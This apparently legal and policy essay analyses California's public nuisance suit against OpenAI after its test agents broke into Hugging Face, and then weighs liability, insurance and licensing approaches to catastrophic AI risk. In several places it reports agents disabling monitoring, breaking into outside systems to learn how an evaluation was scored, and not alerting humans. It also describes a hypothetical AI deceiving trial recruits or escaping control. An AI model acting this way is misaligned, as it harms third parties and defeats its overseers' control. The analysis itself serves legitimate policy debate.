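*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. California's attorney general has been able to seek this remedy, called disgorgement, under the Unfair Competition Law since 2024. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants damages too, but the complaint's title does not mention them and neither claim normally entitles the state to them.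 Hugging Face would probably receive nothing.

Bonta supports the case with OpenAI's disclosures. In early October the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, as Boone recounts. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Using OpenAI's disclosures against it could discourage other developers from publishing bad news, although the accusation about the subpoenas gives them a reason not to hide it.

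### The dispute over "rogue" AI

Many people have described the agents as rogue. In a press release, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall referred to the threat from "rogue AI" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The consumer group Public Citizen wrote of OpenAI's "rogue AI agent".

Bonta objects to this description in paragraph 2 of the complaint, where he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue systems. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In Deborah Stone's terms, the story of rogue systems makes the break-in look accidental or at worst inadvertent. Bonta's account is closer to what she calls an intentional cause, since he says OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead.

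The choice of words has legal consequences. Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who developed or used an AI system have not been able to argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", a rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which would be a natural defence for OpenAI because it called the event "unprecedented".

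The evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble looks fairly strong. According to the state, the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to Bot Mutiny, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, alleges that the company took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents turned to Hugging Face on 10 July.

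"Entirely foreseeable" still goes too far. The state itself alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs, and missing a sign is carelessness rather than knowledge. Its allegation that the models behave unpredictably does not contradict its claim of foreseeability, because the owner of a tiger can foresee an attack without knowing when it will happen or who the victim will be.

Bonta also needs the facts that lead people to call the agents "rogue". His best evidence of continuing danger is that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of them. He can consistently say that the agents escaped and that the company is to blame, just as a chemical plant is responsible for a leak it did not intend. Law360's headline on LASST's suit, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, combines the two ideas.

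The word may matter less in court than in the press. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a careless developer heavily even when the AI chose the crime. California courts also normally try claims for abatement and for unfair competition penalties without a jury, so a judge would decide whether the attack was foreseeable.

### Who pays for protection

In paragraph 8, Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to defend their computers against AI companies' "unsafe experiments". His office put the same argument at the top of its press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

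Pollution law follows the same reasoning. The neighbours in *Boomer* had no dealings with Atlantic Cement but had to live with its dust or move. A hospital that has never bought anything from OpenAI must similarly choose between paying for stronger computer security and accepting a greater risk of attack. OpenAI gains from testing quickly and saves money if it tests carelessly, while part of the cost falls on the hospital. If OpenAI had to pay that cost, it would have a reason to contain its agents better.

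LASST makes the same argument more sharply. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions. LASST points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The advice was sensible, but part of the threat came from OpenAI itself.

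The break-in is an easier case than most pollution because investigators could trace it to a single company. But it is harder in another way, because Atlantic Cement's dust fell on the same land day after day, whereas most of the AI incidents investigated by late September had caused no known real-world harm. Hospitals and businesses would have to defend their computers against human hackers anyway, so OpenAI is responsible only for the extra cost that its agents create, which nobody has estimated.

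### Unsold models and an outside victim

At his press conference, Bonta compared AI to familiar products, saying that companies should not build or test dangerous things without safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy." But he did not bring a product liability claim. Such a claim would fit badly because OpenAI had not sold or released the experimental models. Hugging Face was also not a customer for them, although that alone would not defeat the claim.

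Hugging Face could try a negligence claim, which covers carelessness during testing, or a claim under computer crime laws. It had not sued by the end of September. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed this to unspecified "structural reasons". One possible reason is that a platform for sharing models may not want to sue one of the largest developers.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act presents a different difficulty because it punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without authorisation. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. Prosecutors would have to find a person with the necessary intention, or persuade a court to attribute the agent's choices to the company.

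Lawyers also disagree about whether consumer protection law applies. MLex (2026) quotes Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, who considers it a "stretch" to apply that law to an internal test with no direct effect on consumers. A creative lawyer could make the argument, he said, but "a wise judge would not accept it". Vivian Dong of LASST suggested treating OpenAI's public statements about safety, including its blog posts, as advertising and comparing them with what the company did. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, said these statutes are most flexible when attorneys general use them.

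Raul's objection is strong against a claim about the tests themselves but much weaker against Dong's theory, which resembles the deception part of Bonta's case. But OpenAI could satisfy an order against deception by describing its tests more modestly. Nuisance gives Bonta a more direct way to seek an order about how OpenAI tests its models.

### Lead paint and opioids

California's best precedent is a lead paint case. Ten cities and counties sued paint companies, and in 2014 a judge ordered three of the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard from homes. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court upheld the companies' liability but limited the remedy to homes built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

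The appeals court held the paint companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous, not just because they had made or sold a dangerous product. This helps explain why Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. A judge who concluded that OpenAI had merely missed the warning signs might find the case quite different from *ConAgra*.

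The opioid litigation shows how much pressure a public nuisance claim can put on defendants. Thousands of state and local governments sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies over addiction and overdoses, most alleging public nuisance. Settlements have exceeded $50 billion, and governments must spend most of the money on treatment, prevention and similar measures. Three large distributors also agreed to set up a shared system for tracking shipments, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids. But settlements set no precedent, and many defendants paid partly because thousands of trials would have been ruinously expensive.

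Two state supreme courts rejected the theory. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer does not control its product after the sale, and that nuisance law could leave it liable indefinitely. In 2024, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, which removed the legal basis for an order that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart pay about $650 million to two counties.

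Neither opioid ruling binds a California judge, and both concerned products that had left the defendants' control. OpenAI's agents were running in its own research environment when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had not sold these models, which makes a product claim fit badly but also removes the main objection to a nuisance claim in both rulings. A state may therefore find it easier to bring a nuisance claim over an internal experiment than over a chatbot with millions of users. Florida's nuisance count is more vulnerable to the Oklahoma court's reasoning.

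One of the Oklahoma court's objections still applies, because Hugging Face's servers are private property and a break-in is normally a wrong against their owner. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's AI policy manager, said the agents read no datasets, models or other user records. Raul doubts that the break-in is a good test of nuisance law, since he saw no "obviously significant" damage beyond the cost of investigation and repair.

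Bonta argues that the public right at stake is much wider than one company's servers. The state says that any computer or network connected to the internet is at risk, and lists other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. According to Barmann, it also fears for power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. This makes the danger public, but it also shifts the case's focus from a past attack to possible future ones. Judges can order a defendant to prevent a threatened nuisance, though they generally want proof that the harm is likely. The state's best evidence of that is the list of past incidents.

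### A claim without limits

Courts have long worried that almost any harmful business could count as a public nuisance. In *Tioga Public School District v. United States Gypsum* (1993), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court warned that nuisance could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". If it did, plaintiffs would not need to prove a defect or breach of a specific duty, and companies could not know in advance what was unlawful.

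The worry applies to Bonta's theory. If a company creates a nuisance by testing software in a way that endangers other people's computers, a business may also create one by failing to update servers that hackers then use to attack others. *ConAgra* suggests one limit, since it required knowledge of the hazard. A judge could also require repeated incidents and control over whatever does the damage. Most businesses with poor security would not meet those requirements, but OpenAI would, on the state's account.

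Private plaintiffs must also normally have suffered a different kind of injury from the rest of the public. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, a plaintiff in Hawaii alleged public nuisance in 2025 and wanted ChatGPT kept out of the state until OpenAI showed it had comprehensive safety measures. An attorney general doesn't have to prove a distinct injury, and voters can remove one who overreaches.

A more practical objection is that it is unclear what a judge would order. OpenAI's tests leave no site to clean up, as lead paint does, so abatement would mainly mean changing how the company works. A judge would have to decide how isolated a test environment must be and who should watch it. Judge Bergan refused to take on that kind of task in *Boomer*, where the technology was much simpler. A judge could appoint an independent expert to check compliance, but would still need to give the expert a standard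 to apply.

A badly written order could also make AI less safe. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to the state, the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards during its experiments. Testers have a good reason to do this, because testing a model that refuses every request shows little about what it could do for someone who had disabled its refusals. If a judge made such tests too risky to run, developers would know less about their models. An order requiring stronger containment would be better, because OpenAI could go on measuring dangerous abilities.

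OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He is partly right, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But a polluter usually cannot avoid a court order by showing that others pollute too, and the state alleges specific failures at OpenAI. His point supports an industry-wide rule more than it supports dismissing the case.

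### Other responses to the break-in

OpenAI first described the break-in as a "security incident during model evaluation", a phrase from the title of the blog post cited in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Pusateri later spoke of "misalignment", the researchers' term for AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. Both descriptions suggest technical remedies. OpenAI published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. These measures may well prevent further attacks, but the company chose them itself and no outsider can enforce them.

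*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This supports Bonta's doubts that the agents had gone rogue, since they were apparently trying to succeed in a test that OpenAI had set. But according to passages quoted in LASST's complaint, METR also found that some of the agents had recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and that none tried to alert a human. METR could publish these findings but had no power to impose a remedy.

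LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and that this was also an unfair business practice. As a private group, LASST has to show an injury of its own, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST seeks only injunctions, not damages. One would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" entering computers without authorisation or causing its agents to do so. The word "knowingly" could weaken the order, because OpenAI says it learned of this attack only when Hugging Face told it. Pusateri called the suit "completely without merit".

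In August, fifteen states, all with Republican attorneys general, wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They demanded that the company keep its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The last demand resembles a permit rule because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the letter is not legally binding.

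Alabama then opened an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Its subpoena makes 16 requests, which cover the safety measures around the tests, employees who raised concerns, other intrusions, and any losses. The subpoena does not specifically request OpenAI's advertising or statements to consumers, which would be the obvious evidence of deception and which the FTC did request in October. Alabama seems to have used its consumer statute mainly for the power to demand documents. Marshall called the break-in an "AI lab leak", which suggests a failure of containment, and the requests fit that much better than deception.

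Representative Greg Casar of Texas treated the break-in as a matter for congressional oversight. He asked OpenAI for the agents' logs, and in a letter of 2 September Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the company's reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released them. Public Citizen described a threat to national security and public safety and called for a congressional investigation.

| Who responded | Category or description | Remedy sought or adopted |
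|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security incident, misalignment | Its own safeguards and reports |
| METR | Behaviour to explain | Published findings |
| LASST | Computer crime as an unfair business practice | Injunctions, no damages |
| Fifteen states | Possible breach of consumer and privacy law | A halt to the tests until OpenAI shows they are safe |
| Alabama | Possible deceptive trade practice | Documents, with a lawsuit possible later |
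| Casar | Matter for congressional oversight | Release of the logs |
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Abatement, injunction, penalties and surrender of profits |

LASST, the fifteen states and California all want OpenAI to change how it develops or tests its models, although they categorize the break-in differently. This suggests that they started with the remedy and looked for a law that might provide it. The categories still affect what each must prove and what it can obtain. LASST has to establish its own injury before a judge will consider the hacking, while California can skip that step and also ask for penalties. The fifteen states could make their demand without proving anything, but OpenAI was free to refuse it.

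## Which categories can deal with catastrophic risk

California's nuisance suit arose from a break-in whose known harm was modest. A *catastrophic risk* is a small or unknown chance of something far worse, such as mass death, enormous losses or humans permanently losing control over AI. No court has dealt with an AI catastrophe, so the best evidence about which harm categories could help prevent one comes from the economics of accidents and the law on other dangerous activities, such as blasting and nuclear power.

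### When lawsuits fall short

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine whether lawsuits or safety regulation will control a danger better. Companies usually understand their own risks and precautions better than officials do, which favors lawsuits. Lawsuits also tend to cost less, since nobody pays for one until harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to check careful companies too. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might do or would probably avoid a lawsuit. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities involving significant hazards to health or the environment "ought to be directly constrained in important ways".

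Lawsuits have less of their usual advantage over regulation for the most powerful AI models. Only a handful of companies build these models, so inspecting every company would be cheap compared with inspecting every factory. The companies know more than officials but still cannot reliably predict what their models will do.

Shavell's two arguments for regulation can serve as tests of a harm category, and the AI cases suggest two more. The four questions are:

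- Does the category act before anyone gets hurt?
- Does it reach harms without identifiable victims?
- Does it work when the company cannot pay?
- Does it cover systems that the developer has not released?

Acting before harm occurs matters because compensation cannot undo mass death, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. Covering unreleased systems also matters, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a thief could copy a model's weights before its release.

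### A loss larger than the company

Suppose a company's AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year. The expected loss is $1 billion. If a $200 million precaution would remove the risk, then under the Hand formula the company should take it, because it costs less than the expected loss.

Now suppose the company is worth $500 billion. It cannot lose more than that, however large the disaster, so its own expected loss is $500 billion divided by 10,000, or $50 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the $200 million precaution and save $150 million. In general, a company with assets A faces an expected liability of

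P × min(L, A),

where P is the probability of the harm and min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the company's assets. Once the loss exceeds the assets, making the disaster ten times worse adds nothing to the company's bill.

A company would have to be worth $2 trillion to have a financial reason to buy this precaution. OpenAI would face $85 million at the $850 billion valuation Florida cites.

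Executives also care about their reputations, their companies' survival and their own lives, so many would take the precaution anyway. But a company that spends $200 million and several months on safety may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and people easily persuade themselves that a 1 in 10,000 risk is zero.

A company can also be judgment-proof without causing a catastrophe, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists several responses. A court can hold another party with control over the company liable, much as Megan Garcia asked a court to do with Google. Legislators can require a minimum level of assets, but no AI developer could meet a $10 trillion requirement. They can also use criminal penalties or safety regulation.

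Another response is to charge for the risk instead of the harm. A regulator could tax the developer in this example $1 billion for running the system without the precaution. The developer could easily pay, because that is 0.2% of its value, so it would buy the precaution to avoid the tax. But the regulator would need to know P, and nobody has an accurate figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

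### Abnormally dangerous activities

US law has a sixth category for activities that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage from flying debris even if they took every reasonable precaution. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine.

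Many US courts decide whether an activity is *abnormally dangerous* by weighing six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would probably be
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

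A newer version of the *Restatement* has just two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon.

Training the most powerful AI models seems to meet some of these conditions. Very few organisations do it, although vast numbers of people use the results. The harm could be extremely serious, and developers have publicly said so. The likelihood of such harm is much less clear. Blasting had injured many people before judges imposed strict liability for it, whereas no AI system has caused a catastrophe and experts disagree about whether one will. AI could also bring very large benefits. Location hardly matters, since a model can do damage anywhere with an internet connection.

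The hardest factor to apply is whether reasonable care could remove the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the railway that paid for the clean-up sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. An AI developer could make the same argument, but telling the court that careful testing would have prevented an accident would help any victim who accused the developer of testing carelessly.

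Abraham and Sharkey include strict liability among the rules that might suit some kinds of AI harm. The economic case for it is that it affects how much of an activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. In Shavell's model, a careful company under negligence ignores the harm that remains after it has taken care. Suppose a developer could earn $12 million from one more training run. Running it carefully would cost $10 million and still leave an expected $5 million of harm to other people. The total cost, including that harm, would be $15 million, so the run isn't worth doing unless it also brings benefits the developer can't charge for. Under negligence the developer would owe nothing for the remaining harm and would make $2 million. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $3 million and would cancel the run.

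Shavell gives research and development as an example of an activity whose level courts would find hard to judge. His point supports Weil's worry that courts will check a developer's safety techniques without asking whether the developer should have built the system.

Strict liability has no effect on the judgment-proof problem. The $500 billion company would owe damages after a catastrophe even if it had been careful, but its expected payment would still be $50 million, because it could not pay more than it had.

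### Punitive damages after a warning

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Weil tries to solve that problem by making companies pay earlier. He proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, along with punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe.

In an example from Weil, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. The case is a warning of a much bigger danger, because a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had the chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover the side effects, and Weil would add damages for the risk of the disaster that did not happen.

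In the earlier example, the company faces $50 million of a $1 billion expected loss, which leaves $950 million uncovered. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the system will cause a smaller accident that exposes the danger. Dividing $950 million by 1% gives punitive damages of $95 billion, which a $500 billion company can pay. Before the accident, the company's expected liability is 1% of $95 billion, or $950 million, plus the original $50 million. This equals the whole $1 billion expected loss, so the company has good reason to buy the $200 million precaution.

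An older rule covers polluters who are hard to catch. Shavell explains that if only one in four ends up paying, damages should be four times the harm. Weil applies the same reasoning to a catastrophe after which nobody could collect damages.

The proposal depends on warning events being much more common than catastrophes. The table varies the chance of a warning event and holds the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, on the assumption that the precaution would prevent both.

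| Chance of a warning event | Punitive damages needed | Most the company could pay | Total expected liability | Buys the $200 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $95 billion | $95 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| 0.1% | $950 billion | $500 billion | $550 million | Yes |
| 0.02% | $4.75 trillion | $500 billion | $150 million | No |

At 0.1% the company expects ten warnings for every catastrophe. It would take this precaution but skip one costing $600 million, even though that one would also be worth taking. Weil similarly calculates that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, punitive damages probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks, and he would consider requiring official approval, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

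Current law would not allow these awards. Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article. He thinks judges could change both rules but that legislatures are more likely to. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the victims of the drug trial won $100 million, punitive damages of $95 billion would be 950 times as much. Congress could instead make the payment a penalty owed to the government, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

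A judge would also have to estimate the probabilities of two unlikely events. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, their recommended awards will differ roughly tenfold. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better estimates, but the uncertainty looks too large for a court to resolve soon.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model to avoid small, visible misbehaviour. In reply to a reader who raised a related worry, Weil agreed that this could happen. He would award the extra damages only where the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible in principle, but the court would have to estimate this as well.

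The July 2026 break-in looks like the kind of warning Weil had in mind, but it has not led to the kind of lawsuit his proposal needs. A judge can add damages for the wider risk only if someone with a compensable injury sues, and Hugging Face had not sued by the end of September.

Critics object that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that if a system's benefits outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at much the same pace. His argument holds only if developers can charge for most of the benefits. A new medicine discovered with AI may be worth far more to patients and taxpayers than the developer earns from it, so full liability could stop projects that would benefit the public.

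He also proposes requiring developers to buy insurance in proportion to how dangerous their systems could be, so nobody could train or release a system until an insurer agreed to cover it. The insurer would then act somewhat like a permit office, but it would have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium and could not pay for a $10 trillion loss.

Weil accepts that liability has other limits. Nobody could sue over a general spread of misinformation, and governments that develop AI are usually immune from lawsuits and care less about money than companies do.

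### Nuclear power as a model

Nuclear power regulation combines several of these approaches. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it can build or run a reactor, and the commission keeps its own inspectors at every plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for accidents. Congress passed it because private insurers would not cover anything close to the cost of a major accident, and electricity companies did not want to build reactors without protection.

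Since 2024, the owner of a large US nuclear reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and pooled payments total a little over $16 billion, which is also the limit on the industry's liability. Congress has promised to consider further action if damage exceeds that limit, but has not committed any particular sum.

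Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a nuclear plant cannot defend itself after a serious accident by arguing that it was careful, so its liability is close to strict. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's limit on liability in 1978, partly because the Act gives victims a more certain source of money than an ordinary lawsuit against a bankrupt company.

The law has had little practical testing. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the owners of other reactors never had to contribute. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, so $16 billion would cover only a small part of the cost of a similar accident.

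Capping liability weakens the incentive to be careful, so Weil argues that the Price-Anderson approach makes sense only for compensating victims. Most of the prevention has to come from licensing and inspection. The pool helps a little, because each owner may have to pay for other owners' accidents. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

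Several parts of this model would transfer well to AI. Few companies would need a licence, inspectors could work inside them, and compulsory insurance would help pay for moderately large accidents. But regulators know how reactors fail and how to prevent it, while Weil points out that current methods for making AI behave as intended are imperfect and may not work on more powerful systems. He concludes that no regulator could write rules that ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. He is probably right about detailed engineering rules, but a regulator could still stop a model whose developer cannot show that it is safe.

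Unlike an AI model, a reactor stays where its owner built it, and a thief cannot copy it. A pool for AI would also be much smaller relative to the possible losses. If five leading developers each promised $50 billion, the resulting $250 billion would cover 2.5% of a $10 trillion loss. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw that led to a catastrophe at one company could well exist at the others.

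Weil also blames nuclear regulation for almost entirely stifling the industry in the United States. That seems exaggerated, because high interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand and, later, cheap gas also discouraged new plants. The example is still a fair warning that a licensing system can make a useful technology more expensive.

### The categories compared

The following table applies the four tests to the harm categories. It describes each category as US law now stands, without Weil's changes.

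| Category | Acts before harm | Harms without identifiable victims | Company cannot pay | Unreleased systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Only to stop copying | No | No | Only over unlawful copying |
| Fraud and false claims | Yes, against false statements | Yes, if a regulator sues | Partly, through orders | Only if the company must report on them |
| Defective product | Rarely | No | No | No |
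| Negligence | Rarely | No | No | Yes |
| Public nuisance | Yes, if harm is likely | Yes | Partly, through orders | Yes, on California's theory |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Rarely | No | No | Yes |
| Pollution-style permit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what needs a permit |

Permits deal best with catastrophic risk because they bind a company before it harms anyone, while it still has money. The comparison is a little unfair to lawsuits, because it sets an ideal permit against lawsuits as they really work. A permit office can lack expertise, approve too much under industry pressure, or refuse useful systems because officials get blamed for disasters but not for delays. It also has to measure danger, and AI tests are still an unreliable guide to it.

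Public nuisance is the strongest type of lawsuit for dealing with catastrophic risk because a court can issue an order before any harm occurs, but a judge would be unlikely to grant one over a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

### Bills before Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it, but none is law yet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of these proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

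| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main restriction | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Official approval before release | Water pollution permit |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards and possible limits on growth | Nuclear licence, plus liability for harm to outsiders |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Power to block, but no binding safety standards | Inspection and disclosure |

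Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make AI releases illegal until an official approved them, as US water law has done with discharges since 1972. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies. He described developers losing control of "rogue" agents as science fiction come to life. California's attorney general rejects talk of rogue AI but demands similar outside control.

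The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, has the widest reach. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. Companies would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, much as the owner of a pet tiger is liable for a bite that nobody intended.

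The sponsors describe the same proposal differently in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, stresses civil penalties and emergency powers, and argues that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy, a Republican, compares the evaluations to companies showing they have "done their homework". Their coalition may be easier to hold together because each can defend the bill in her own terms.

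One part of the draft SAFE AI Act goes beyond every category in the table. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or what companies put into developing them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to ban fully automated AI research. These rules would address the danger that developers will lose control of a process that is still under way, which no plaintiff could describe as an injury.

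Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI had not released the models. The SAFE AI Act draft would come closer because it covers internal use. But the agents escaped while OpenAI was evaluating them, so a law that requires more evaluations also needs rules for containing models during those evaluations.

Timing may be the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, and AI could change a great deal in that time. The White House is moving faster on safety audits, and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors.

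Other proposals mix the categories differently. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would combine a duty of care, the basis of negligence law, with a power to block models, but would also override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers on the same day that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for "catastrophic" risks. The two plans complement each other, since lawsuits are suited to injuries that have already happened and regulation to injuries that must be prevented.

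Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. In 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Anthropic asked lawmakers to focus on deterrence rather than enforcement before harm occurs. Weil agreed with Anthropic about detailed safety rules but replied that deterrence could not work for a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

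### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers think catastrophe is the wrong starting point for AI policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expected its effects to be large but to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and keep people in charge of important decisions. They thought the existing categories could deal with most AI harms, with regulators and courts adapting them to hospitals, cars and banks as problems appear.

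"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI could cause serious harm, but argues that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. It recommends that governments aim for *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. If criminals use AI to write malicious software, for example, better computer security will help whichever model they use. A licensing system that limits powerful AI to a few companies could reduce resilience by concentrating power and making one company's failure more damaging.

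The case for spending $200 million to prevent a $10 trillion loss depends on the estimated probability of that loss, and nobody can show that the illustrative figure of 1 in 10,000 is right. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected loss would be $1 million and the spending would be wasteful. A licensing law that delayed useful medical systems could then do more expected harm than the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

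Nobody can show that it is wrong either, and OpenAI's 2026 disclosures about the July break-in and biological threats make it harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can fairly reply that the break-in did limited damage and that its causes included poor isolation, an ordinary security failure. But the company that failed to isolate its agents was among the best funded and most experienced in the industry, so there is reason not to rely on every developer to take ordinary precautions.

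Regulation can also be justified when the probability of catastrophe is uncertain. The *Ethyl Corp.* ruling on leaded petrol let officials act without proof of harm, and the risk of irreversible loss gives them more reason to act early. But restrictions should be proportionate to the evidence. Secure storage of model weights, proper isolation of dangerous tests and compulsory incident reports are worth having even if catastrophe is very unlikely, because they also help prevent ordinary theft and hacking. Compulsory approval for every advanced model costs much more, and the case for it depends far more on how likely a catastrophe is.
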